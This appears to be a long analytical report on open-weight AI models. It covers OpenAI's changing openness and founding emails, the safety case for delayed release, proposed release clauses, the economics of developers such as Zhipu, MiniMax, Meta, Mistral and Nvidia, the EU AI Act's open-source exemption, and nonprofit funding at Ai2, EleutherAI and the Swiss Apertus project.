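The founders' emails may matter if a court ever interprets OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. *Not for Private Gain* explains that Delaware courts follow the plain meaning of a certificate and consider outside evidence only if the words are ambiguous, as these arguably are. In May 2015 Altman suggested to Musk a nonprofit structure through which the technology "belongs to the world", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 2 January 2016, 25 days after OpenAI filed the certificate, Sutskever wrote to the other founders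 about an essay on the dangers of open AI. The essay concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable very quickly. Sutskever wrote that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group build the unsafe kind if it had enough hardware.

Sutskever concluded in an email to Musk that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI, but the main text of its post left out the end of Sutskever's sentence. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* includes that part, where Sutskever called sharing everything the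 right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

The emails show that OpenAI's founders discussed the safety reason for secrecy three years before it had any investors, which helps OpenAI's case. But they also show that openness was partly a way to attract researchers, which OpenAI did not tell the public.

### What OpenAI told the tax authority

Eight months after that exchange, OpenAI applied to the IRS for tax exemption. It called regularly publishing its research "central to the mission" and promised to share its software under open-source licences. It had no plans to develop commercial products and intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The passages ABC News quotes from the application do not mention that OpenAI might become less open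 as it made progress.

Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that a charity may change its plans if it reports the change on its annual returns, and that OpenAI had done so. The IRS can withdraw a charity's tax exemption if the charity abandons its purpose, but it cannot order the charity to publish code. Losing the exemption would cost the charity money without giving the public any more access to its models.

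The annual returns also contain a mission statement. The 2016 version ended with a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares nine years of returns and shows that OpenAI dropped this wording in 2018. Outsiders learn of such changes late. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its 2024 statement, but Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, noticed this only after the return became public in November 2025.

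OpenAI stated its intentions more openly in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles separate from its legal charter. It said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Anyone who joined or gave money after that had been warned that OpenAI expected to publish less.

### From GPT-2 to closed models and back to open weights

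In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing paragraphs, but released only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full 1.5 billion in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full-size model in August, using about $50,000 of computing. The staged release delayed access to a full-size model by nine months at most, and OpenAI could still have decided to withhold its own until the last stage.

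In June 2020, seven weeks after it changed its certificate, OpenAI launched GPT-3 as a paid service and did not release the model's weights. It gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, most people could not afford to run such a large model, and a service let OpenAI cut off misuse. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. It continued to publish the weights of some smaller models, such as Whisper, which turns speech into text.

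OpenAI's policy shifted again after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025. Altman said that month that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI's staff had trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI kept the training data private, so the models are open-weight but not fully open.

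OpenAI's open releases now include those two models, versions of them that classify harmful content, Whisper, and the code for its programming tool Codex, but its strongest models remain closed. The 2015 wording arguably allows all of this, which is a good reason not to copy it.

### Why released weights strengthen the case for discretion

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block the users who exploit it, retrain the model or switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can do none of these things. The model's own safeguards give little protection, because users can remove them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Users may also find new ways to make a model more capable years after its release, so tests on the day of release can miss what it will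 eventually be able to do.

A developer that waits can still release the model later, while one that releases it cannot take it back. This makes waiting valuable when the risk is uncertain. Suppose a year's delay costs the public benefits worth *B*. Let *p* be the chance that a year of tests would reveal an ability that would otherwise cause harm *H*, and *q* the chance that someone else publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Waiting is better if

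(1 − *q*) × *p* × *H* > *B*

If *B* is $100 million, *H* is $10 billion and nobody else would publish such a model, a 1 per cent chance of finding the danger is enough to justify the delay. If there is an 80 per cent chance that someone else would publish one, the chance of finding the danger has to be 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the argument is strongest for the leading developer and much weaker for a group whose rivals have already released a similar model.

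The argument supports delaying a model's release better than it supports permanent secrecy, because an old model adds less danger as stronger ones become freely available. But Sutskever was concerned about releasing the science as well as the finished model, and published methods could help a rival build something more capable than the original.

### Safety and commercial motives

The freedom to decide whether to release a model is also worth a lot of money, because a company can charge for access to a closed model and secrecy about its methods slows down competitors. OpenAI favoured openness when it needed researchers and closed its models when it began to sell them, so its stated principles changed at about the same time as its interests. But the models also became more capable in those years, so concerns about safety could also explain the change.

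Old models offer a better test of why a developer withholds weights. A developer that does so mainly for safety should be willing to release them once better open models exist, while one with commercial reasons may keep them private for as long as they could help a rival. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 from its service in January 2024, when people could already download stronger models, but it does not seem to have published the weights. Safety is a poor explanation for that, but the reason may not be commercial either, because a release takes staff time and could expose OpenAI to more copyright claims over the training data.

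The facts a company withholds can also indicate its motive. Publishing the amount of electricity used in training, or the broad sources of the data, would give little help to a terrorist but might help a competitor, so OpenAI's silence on both for GPT-4 suggests a commercial motive. Delaying a model even for paying customers is good evidence of a safety motive, because the company loses revenue. Kolter's testimony that his committee had delayed models therefore counts in OpenAI's favour, though nobody outside the company knows how much the delays cost.

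OpenAI's August 2025 open-weight release fits both explanations. OpenAI tested the models for misuse first, as a cautious developer would, but it returned to open weights only after a rival had made them popular.

### Clauses a founder could write today

A founder who accepts the safety argument could promise delayed release. A clause might require the company to publish each model's weights and training code two years after its first sale, unless an independent body finds in writing that releasing them would create a specific serious danger. The finding should expire after a year unless the body renews it.

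Software companies already use a version of this. Under the Business Source License, anyone can read the code immediately, but some commercial uses are prohibited until a fixed date, at most four years later, when the code becomes open source. HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing cloud computing, adopted it in 2023. The company doesn't have to do anything when the date arrives, because the licence already contains the later permission. But the licence delays only permission, since people have the code from the start. With a dangerous model, the developer has to withhold the weights themselves, so someone must still release them later.

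*Release on dissolution* would make the weights public if the organisation closed. OpenAI's 2015 certificate instead sent any remaining assets to another charity or to a government for a public purpose, and either could have kept the code private. Business customers often arrange for an outside agent to give them a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt, but the public does not normally get a copy. When the company behind the 3D graphics program Blender closed in 2002, its investors agreed to release the code for €100,000, which users raised in seven weeks. A release clause in the company's contracts with its investors could have saved users the money. An AI company's creditors might fight such a clause because the weights could be the company's most valuable asset, so the founder should grant the public a licence at the start that takes effect on closure.

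Both clauses fail if the company deletes the weights or refuses to hand them over. A trustee who holds a copy can solve this, but needs the training code and instructions as well as the weights, a new deposit for each model, and written authority to publish without the company's consent. A complete copy would attract thieves, so the company could encrypt it and divide the key among five people, any three of whom could unlock it.

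The closest working example is Qt, a toolkit for building software interfaces. In 1998 its owner, Trolltech, and the volunteers behind the KDE desktop set up the KDE Free Qt Foundation. If the owner goes more than 12 months without releasing a free version, the foundation may publish Qt under a permissive licence. The owner and KDE each have two seats on the foundation's board, and KDE's representatives prevail in a tie. The agreement has remained in force through several changes of owner, and the foundation has never had to use its power. In 2020 KDE's representative reported that the current owner was considering limiting new versions to paying users for a year, about the longest delay the agreement allows.

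No leading AI developer appears to have given its weights to an outside trustee with the authority to publish them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions, but it did not promise to publish them.

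## How companies earn money from models they give away

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computers, including its competitors, can download the model and sell access to it without having paid for the training. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists the usual sources of income for closed developers: fees for use through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software call the model), subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT, and charges for customising a model. Open developers can sell all of these too, but other companies can offer the same services using the same model.

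API prices are per token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The developer's profit is

profit = tokens sold × (price − serving cost) − training cost

The serving cost is the cost of computing each extra token. A rival host has no training cost to recover, so it makes money at any price above its serving cost. If enough hosts compete, the price falls almost to that level, and the developer can no longer recover the training cost from its own sales.

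Suppose a model cost US$50 million to train. At a margin of 50 cents per million tokens, the developer has to sell

50,000,000 ÷ 0.50 = 100 million lots of a million tokens, or 100 trillion tokens

If competition cuts the margin to 5 cents, it has to sell 1,000 trillion.

Software developers can reach hundreds of models through OpenRouter, a marketplace. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) counted 14.37 trillion tokens there for DeepSeek, the most used family of open models, in the year to November 2025. Use of the whole marketplace then grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). AI agents now send 79 per cent of the tokens, and they make a model reread the same text many times during a task. Hosts often charge less for repeated text, so their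 total margin has probably grown more slowly than the number of tokens.

### What competition between hosts does to prices

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared prices on OpenRouter. Sixteen services sold the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold the closed model GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

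A developer that charges $0.23 per million tokens cannot earn a margin of 50 cents per million. Even if serving the model cost nothing, the developer would need to sell about 217 trillion tokens to recover $50 million.

Open models are cheaper partly because many are small and cost little to run. But in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared models of similar ability and found that the open ones were still 90 per cent cheaper. Nagle and Yue found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper than other open models, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

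Low prices would not hurt developers' margins if serving costs fell just as fast. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and attributes almost all of the cost reduction to better software and model design. According to the paper, competition became the main cause of price cuts in May 2024, when DeepSeek started a price war in China with its V2 model. Better software helps a developer's margin only while rivals lack it, and many hosts use the same open-source programs to run models.

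### How much people use open models

No one counts all AI use, so the best evidence comes from marketplaces. The latest figure is from Vercel, a web-hosting company whose AI Gateway works much like OpenRouter. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open models' share of tokens on the gateway passed half in August 2026.

| Period | Marketplace | Open models' share of tokens | Source |
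|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | About 20% | Nagle and Yue |
| Late 2025 | OpenRouter | About a third | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Vercel's AI Gateway | 56% | Kitson |

The rise is probably real, but the last row describes different customers from the first two. OpenRouter handled only about 1 per cent of spending on such services in 2025, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people more willing than most to try open models. These figures all exclude models that companies run on their own machines, which would raise the open share, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, which would lower it.

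A large share of tokens can also bring in little money. In the 2025 data, open models had 20 per cent of the tokens but 4 per cent of the revenue. If open models had 56 per cent of the tokens at the 2025 average prices, their share of revenue would be

(56 × 0.23) ÷ (56 × 0.23 + 44 × 1.86) = about 14 per cent

The developers would then have to share that with every other host.

Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63 to 88 per cent less use than closed models with similar prices and test scores. They estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were cheaper and scored better on the tests. The estimate leaves out reliability, security and the cost of changing suppliers, so customers may have had good reasons not to switch. This is partly good news for open developers, because it means people pay for things other than the model itself.

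The best open models may also command higher prices now. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leading open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a test index and cost 60 per cent as much. This compares the top open and closed models, so it doesn't contradict the 90 per cent discount for models of equal ability.

### Hosting one's own model

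A developer can still beat rival hosts if it runs its model more cheaply than they do. It knows the design best and can prepare its software before the release. In March 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had processed 776 billion tokens in one day with about $87,000 of rented computing, or 11 cents per million tokens. If it had charged everyone the full price of its R1 model, its revenue that day would have been about $562,000, or 72 cents per million. At that margin it could recover $50 million in 105 days. Its actual revenue was much lower, because its app and website were free and it gave discounts at night.

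Company accounts are better evidence than figures from one favourable day. Zhipu (now Z.AI) and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that have published the weights of many of their models, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to their prospectuses, Zhipu lost RMB 2.96 billion in 2024 on revenue of RMB 312 million, and MiniMax lost $465 million on revenue of $30.5 million. The table gives their results for the first half of 2026, from 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) and 虎嗅网's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026). Its dollar figures for Zhipu are converted at about RMB 6.7 to the dollar.

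| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB 954 million ($142 million) | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Share of revenue from API and platform services | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Revenue left after the cost of sales (gross margin) | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Net loss | RMB 2.07 billion ($309 million) | $358 million |

Plenty of customers will pay a developer to run a model they could download. Zhipu's API revenue grew about 28-fold in a year. The difficulty is the margin. 卜 (2026), in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*, reports that MiniMax had $20.8 million left after the cost of sales and spent $297 million on research and development. To cover that research at the same margin, it would have needed half-year revenue of

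297 ÷ 0.179 = about $1.66 billion

That is 14 times what it had. By August its revenue was running at more than $800 million a year, only about a quarter of the amount required.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to openness. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, had an operating loss of about 4 cents per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while Zhipu's net loss was $2.17 per dollar and MiniMax's was $3.07. But Anthropic's revenue is more than a hundred times larger, so its research costs are spread over far more sales. Li Di, a Chinese AI founder quoted by 北京商报, says an ordinary app can serve another user almost for free, but every token takes computing and electricity. Closed developers have this cost too.

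### Open small models and closed large ones

Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models and sells access to its larger, closed Gemini models. It loses few sales this way, because many people who want a small model plan to run it on a laptop or phone and would not have bought access to the large one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face. Gemma remained the base for about a tenth of the new versions that outsiders built from open models, even though Google had released few models in the previous year.

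A company can give away a small model and charge for a larger one, which programmers who learn on the small model may later pay to use. OpenAI does much the same with gpt-oss. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open family, but the company kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed when it launched in September 2025.

The large model earns a premium only while it is better than what people can download, so the public always gets the weaker model. Nagle and Yue measured how long open models took to match the best closed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The average fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025. To recover $50 million in 13 weeks at a margin of 50 cents per million tokens, a company would have to sell about 1.1 trillion tokens a day. In practice it has more time, since customers are slow to switch, but it also has to keep training new models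 to stay ahead.

### Paid commercial licences and Stability AI

A developer can publish its model's weights for researchers and hobbyists but charge businesses for a licence. The current licence from Stability AI, a London company, is free for anyone with less than $1 million in yearly revenue, but larger businesses have to pay. The company needs no computers to serve these customers, so almost the whole fee is margin. But a business can run the weights without telling anyone, and copyright may not protect the weights.

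Stability AI paid for much of the computing behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Two months later it raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. According to company documents seen by Forbes, it expected to earn $11 million in 2023 and spend $99 million on computing and $54 million on wages and other running costs. In December 2023 it introduced a paid membership for commercial use. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024. New investors put in about $80 million that June, and suppliers reportedly forgave around $100 million of debt.

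Stability AI probably lost some sales by releasing its models openly. Midjourney, a closed competitor with no outside investors, reportedly took in about $200 million in 2023 from subscriptions to its image generator. Stability AI could not easily charge for something that people were already running at home. But it was also spending heavily on models for text, sound and video before it had a product that sold well. Even if closing its models had doubled its revenue, it would have covered only about a seventh of its costs.

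Researchers who had worked on Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs in 2024, and it has done better than Stability AI with a similar approach. It gives away some image models, sells commercial licences for others and keeps its best ones behind an API. In December 2025 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion. That does not show the company is profitable, but investors evidently still saw promise in open image models after Stability AI's crisis. Uncontrolled spending seems to explain that crisis better than openness does, though openness left Stability AI with less revenue to recover from its mistakes.

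### Installation and support: Mistral

Banks, armies and hospitals often cannot send their data to an outside service. Mistral, a French developer, installs its models on these customers' own computers and sells tools for adapting them (24matins, *Mistral AI accélère sur l'IA d'entreprise et la souveraineté européenne*, 2026). Customers could download many of these models for free, but they would then have to find engineers to install, adapt and update them. Red Hat built a large business in the same way around the free operating system Linux, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019.

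Mistral raised €3 billion in 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. It counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and HSBC. The announcement doesn't include revenue figures, but the Financial Times reported in February that sales had reached a rate of more than $400 million a year. Mistral is also building its own data centres, so it will depend less on support fees and more on selling computing power.

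Open weights help Mistral win customers because customers can keep using the model if they leave. This also makes it easier for another consultancy to take over the work. Mistral is partly protected because it knows its own models well and because some European governments and companies prefer a European supplier.

Zhipu has shifted from installing models on customers' own computers to selling access through the cloud. Installations brought in 84.8 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 13.5 per cent a year later. The shift helps explain why its gross margin fell from 50 to 26.4 per cent, since the cloud service is new and earns less on each sale. Installation can be more profitable per customer, but every contract takes staff time, while an API can take on thousands of customers in a week.

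### Nvidia, Alibaba and models that sell something else

A company that earns its money elsewhere can treat a free model as advertising or as a way to make its main product more useful. Nvidia sells the chips that run most AI models, and it publishes its own Nemotron models. In the financial year that ended in January 2026, it had revenue of about $216 billion, of which it kept roughly 70 per cent after the cost of sales. To recover a $50 million model, it needs extra chip sales of

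50 ÷ 0.70 = about $71 million

This $50 million is about 0.03 per cent of the company's revenue. A developer with nothing else to sell would need to sell 100 trillion tokens at a margin of 50 cents per million to earn the same amount.

Wired reported in March 2026 that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open models over five years, so it evidently expects a much larger effect on sales. Nvidia has good reason to want many open developers, because customers who depend on a few closed labs may end up running those labs' models on chips the labs designed. Nvidia also benefits when a rival host runs Nemotron, as long as the host uses Nvidia's chips. Lambert and Brand found that Nemotron 3 Super had about 17 to 20 times the downloads they expected for a model of its size and age.

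Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and sells cloud computing that can run them. Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 36 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, to about RMB 43 billion. Qwen did not necessarily cause this growth, because demand for AI computing rose at nearly every cloud company. Qwen also runs well on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, so Alibaba gets a smaller share of the benefit from its free models than Nvidia does. Alibaba still gains if users find its cloud the easiest place to run Qwen.

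Giving models away makes sense for these companies only while the free model helps the main business. If Alibaba decided it could earn more from Qwen directly, it could keep the next version closed, as it did with Qwen3-Max.

### DeepSeek and its parent's hedge fund

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also runs DeepSeek. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early years, so DeepSeek could publish its models without promising outside investors a return. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that High-Flyer managed more than RMB 70 billion (about $10 billion) and had earned its clients about 57 per cent in 2025. A yearly fee of 1 per cent on $10 billion would bring in $100 million, enough to train two models at $50 million each.

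DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. This excludes staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of its chips, so its parent company's real contribution was far larger. Still, low training costs made DeepSeek unusually easy for a parent company to support.

Funding from a parent company works like a large donation, except that the parent owns the result. DeepSeek does not have to earn back its training costs as long as Liang is willing to pay them, but he could close its models at any time. A few bad years at the fund could force him to, because the fund would earn less in fees while leading models became more expensive to train.

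### Why Meta moved from Llama to closed Muse models

Meta used to be the best-known defender of open weights. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that openness did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. He wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's phones. Almost all of Meta's revenue, which was about $201 billion in 2025, comes from advertising. Meta also earned some money directly from Llama by taking a share of revenue from companies that hosted it, according to a court filing unsealed in 2025.

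In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in its Muse family, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Between Llama 3.1 and Muse Spark, several things had changed:

- Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers;
- Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI laboratory;
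- Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened.

People stopped using Llama because other companies had better open models, not because Llama was open. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of use among the ten leading open models on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later. The open models that replaced it came mainly from DeepSeek and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi.

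Those better models may still have changed Meta's view of openness. Meta had hoped outside programmers would improve Llama and build their tools around it. In *New research*, an advertisement on the news site Axios, Meta said people had downloaded Llama 1.2 billion times and that it was becoming an industry standard. Lambert and Brand, who count only the main releases on Hugging Face, put the total at 476 million by March 2026. Once programmers had turned to Qwen and DeepSeek, Meta got less from each free release, while competitors could still learn from anything it published.

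Llama 4's weak reception and the change of leadership are better explanations than a shortage of money, because they fit the timing and Meta could easily have afforded to continue releasing open models. Zuckerberg's safety concerns may have been sincere. In 2024, before Llama fell behind, he had already said that Meta would stop opening its models if it no longer thought this responsible.

### How a model loses the EU's open-source exemption

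A company's way of earning money can also affect its legal duties. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and exempts open-source ones from three requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their developers do not have to:

- keep technical documents ready for the authorities;
- write documentation for companies that build the model into their products;
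- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It must not charge for any of this. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer loses the exemption if it requires payment for commercial use, makes users buy support before they can get the model, or offers the model only on its own site for a fee or alongside advertisements. Collecting users' personal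 data in return for access normally counts as payment too. Developers can still sell optional support, extra tools and premium versions, provided the free model works without them.

The table applies these rules to the business models above, for models below the systemic-risk threshold.

| Source of income | Does the open model keep the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Paid hosting of a model that anyone can also download | Yes |
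| A closed large model sold alongside a free small one | Yes, for the small one |
| Licence fees from businesses | No |
| Optional installation and support | Yes |
| Chips, cloud or advertising sold separately | Yes, if users do not have to buy them or watch the adverts to get the model |
| Money from a parent company | Yes |

Stability AI's revenue limit therefore rules out the exemption. Llama's licence also fails because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, even though nearly everyone can use Llama for free. The European Commission gives such user limits as an example of what disqualifies a licence. It accepts narrow restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and apply equally to everyone.

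The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The exemption is worth too little to decide a large company's business model. It saves paperwork and the cost of a representative, while one big commercial licence could bring in far more. The largest models do not qualify for it, and Llama 3.1's biggest version, for example, took almost four times the threshold amount of computing to train. The exemption matters more to a small developer with no lawyers, which may therefore prefer to sell optional support rather than licences. Rival hosts that only adapt the model have even fewer obligations, because the Commission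 treats them as the developer of a new model only if they use more than about a third of the computing that went into the original.

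## Open models paid for by donors, governments and tokens

A charity or public laboratory does not have to earn back what it spends on a model. It loses nothing if companies download the model and sell access to it at cost, and its donors may be pleased. But it still needs someone to fund the next model. The Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI and a group of Swiss universities have all published language models without needing to recover their costs. Since 2017, OpenCog's developers have instead relied on selling a crypto token.

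### Olmo 3 and its full cost

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014. Its main language models are the Olmo family. In November 2025 it published Olmo 3 in 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, together with the training data, code, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model from successive stages of training. Outsiders can resume training from a checkpoint with different data.

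Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the larger model took 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost was

56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 = about $2.75 million

That is the cost of training one model once the recipe is known, and finding the recipe cost much more. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family, or about $16.7 million at the same hourly price. Experiments, failed runs and comparisons took 82 per cent of those hours. Ai2 also used 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with different chips, to generate training data.

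A donor who paid only for the final runs would therefore cover less than a fifth of the computing. Final runs seem to take a similar share at leading companies. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 23 per cent of spending on research computing at three of them.

Training reasoning models adds to the cost. After the shared stages of training, the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons step by step before answering took 17 times as much energy to finish as the ordinary chat version. The reasoning version learned by attempting problems repeatedly, and its attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

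### Ai2's funders and its changes in 2026

Ai2 spent $145.4 million in 2024, up from $43.6 million in 2021, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. Contributions made up 99 per cent of its revenue. Although people sometimes describe Ai2 as endowed, its net assets at the end of 2024 were $81.5 million, enough for less than seven months. An endowment that paid out 5 per cent a year would have to be far larger to support it:

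145.4 ÷ 0.05 = about $2.9 billion

Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen's estate created. The fund also supports bioscience and environmental work.

The fund used to give Ai2 an overall sum each year. In March 2026 GeekWire reported, citing people with knowledge of the situation, that the fund was moving to grants for specific proposals and would probably favour practical applications over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's mission remained the same and that the fund was still developing its strategy. Ai2 already had the money for all its 2026 programmes.

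That month Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left to work on larger models. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donors' money. Microsoft soon hired Farhadi, Ai2's former chief operating officer and two senior researchers, including Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo. Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, was on Ai2's board in 2024. If he was still a director in March 2026, he should have stayed out of any discussion about keeping the staff Microsoft was recruiting.

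Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo's post-training (the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant), left Ai2 a few months later. In *Farewell Ai2*, published in Interconnects, he wrote that Olmo was influential despite being "far from the frontier in performance", and that open post-training methods were falling further behind.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia also fund Ai2. They are contributing $75 million and $77 million, respectively, to a five-year project to build open models for scientists, as NSF announced in 2025. The total of $152 million is about $30 million a year, a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024, and four universities share in it. The project's computing cluster began work in May 2026. Iz Beltagy, who returned to lead the Olmo team, lists larger training runs among the team's plans in Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), so Ai2 has not given up building general models.

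Neither NSF nor Nvidia is certain to keep supporting open models. Congress sets NSF's budget, and Nvidia supports open models partly because they help it sell chips. Lambert (2026) called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models, but thought the company still had financial reasons to support them.

Ai2's latest releases are small models. In the week of 30 November 2026 it published Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and a research assistant with 4 billion. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Ai2 also received a grant of about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for an applied project to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate up to 50 years ahead.

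### EleutherAI: from volunteers to a charity

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. They published the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of training text, and then a series of models with their weights and code. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022. EleutherAI trained it for about 11 weeks on 96 Nvidia A100 chips provided by the cloud company CoreWeave. The model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which was already 20 months old, and scored lower on most tests. According to EleutherAI, it was still the largest open-source language model in the world for a time.

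EleutherAI's volunteers had jobs elsewhere and came to see this as the main limit on what they could do, The Decoder reported when they set up a nonprofit in early 2023. Nonprofit status also let them accept money from companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI, according to The NonProfit Times. Stability AI had a financial crisis within a year or so. Other funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, so EleutherAI depends less on a single donor than Ai2 does.

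The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts EleutherAI's budget at under $3 million a year. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute* lists assets of $845,000, enough to cover between three and four months of that budget. EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, turned down an investor who promised to raise $100 million if the group gave up its charitable status. She told the Chronicle that foundations still ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?"

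Governments have helped by providing computing time. Biderman told US senators in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that EleutherAI and two partners held the only major grant for advancing AI on the US government's largest supercomputer. She also warned that publishing training data exposes developers to copyright claims. EleutherAI has since helped assemble the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. It no longer tries to build the largest open model, and its 15 full- and part-time staff work on datasets, tests and safety research.

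### Apertus: a model from Swiss public universities

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the Apertus language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released them in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, code and checkpoints under open licences, with scripts for rebuilding the training data. Training the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer. At $2 an hour, that time would cost roughly $12 million. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, has access to more than 20 million GPU-hours a year on Alps. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities for the federal government, has promised the initiative funding from 2025 to 2028. The board could decline to renew that funding, and the supercomputing centre could give time on Alps to other sciences.

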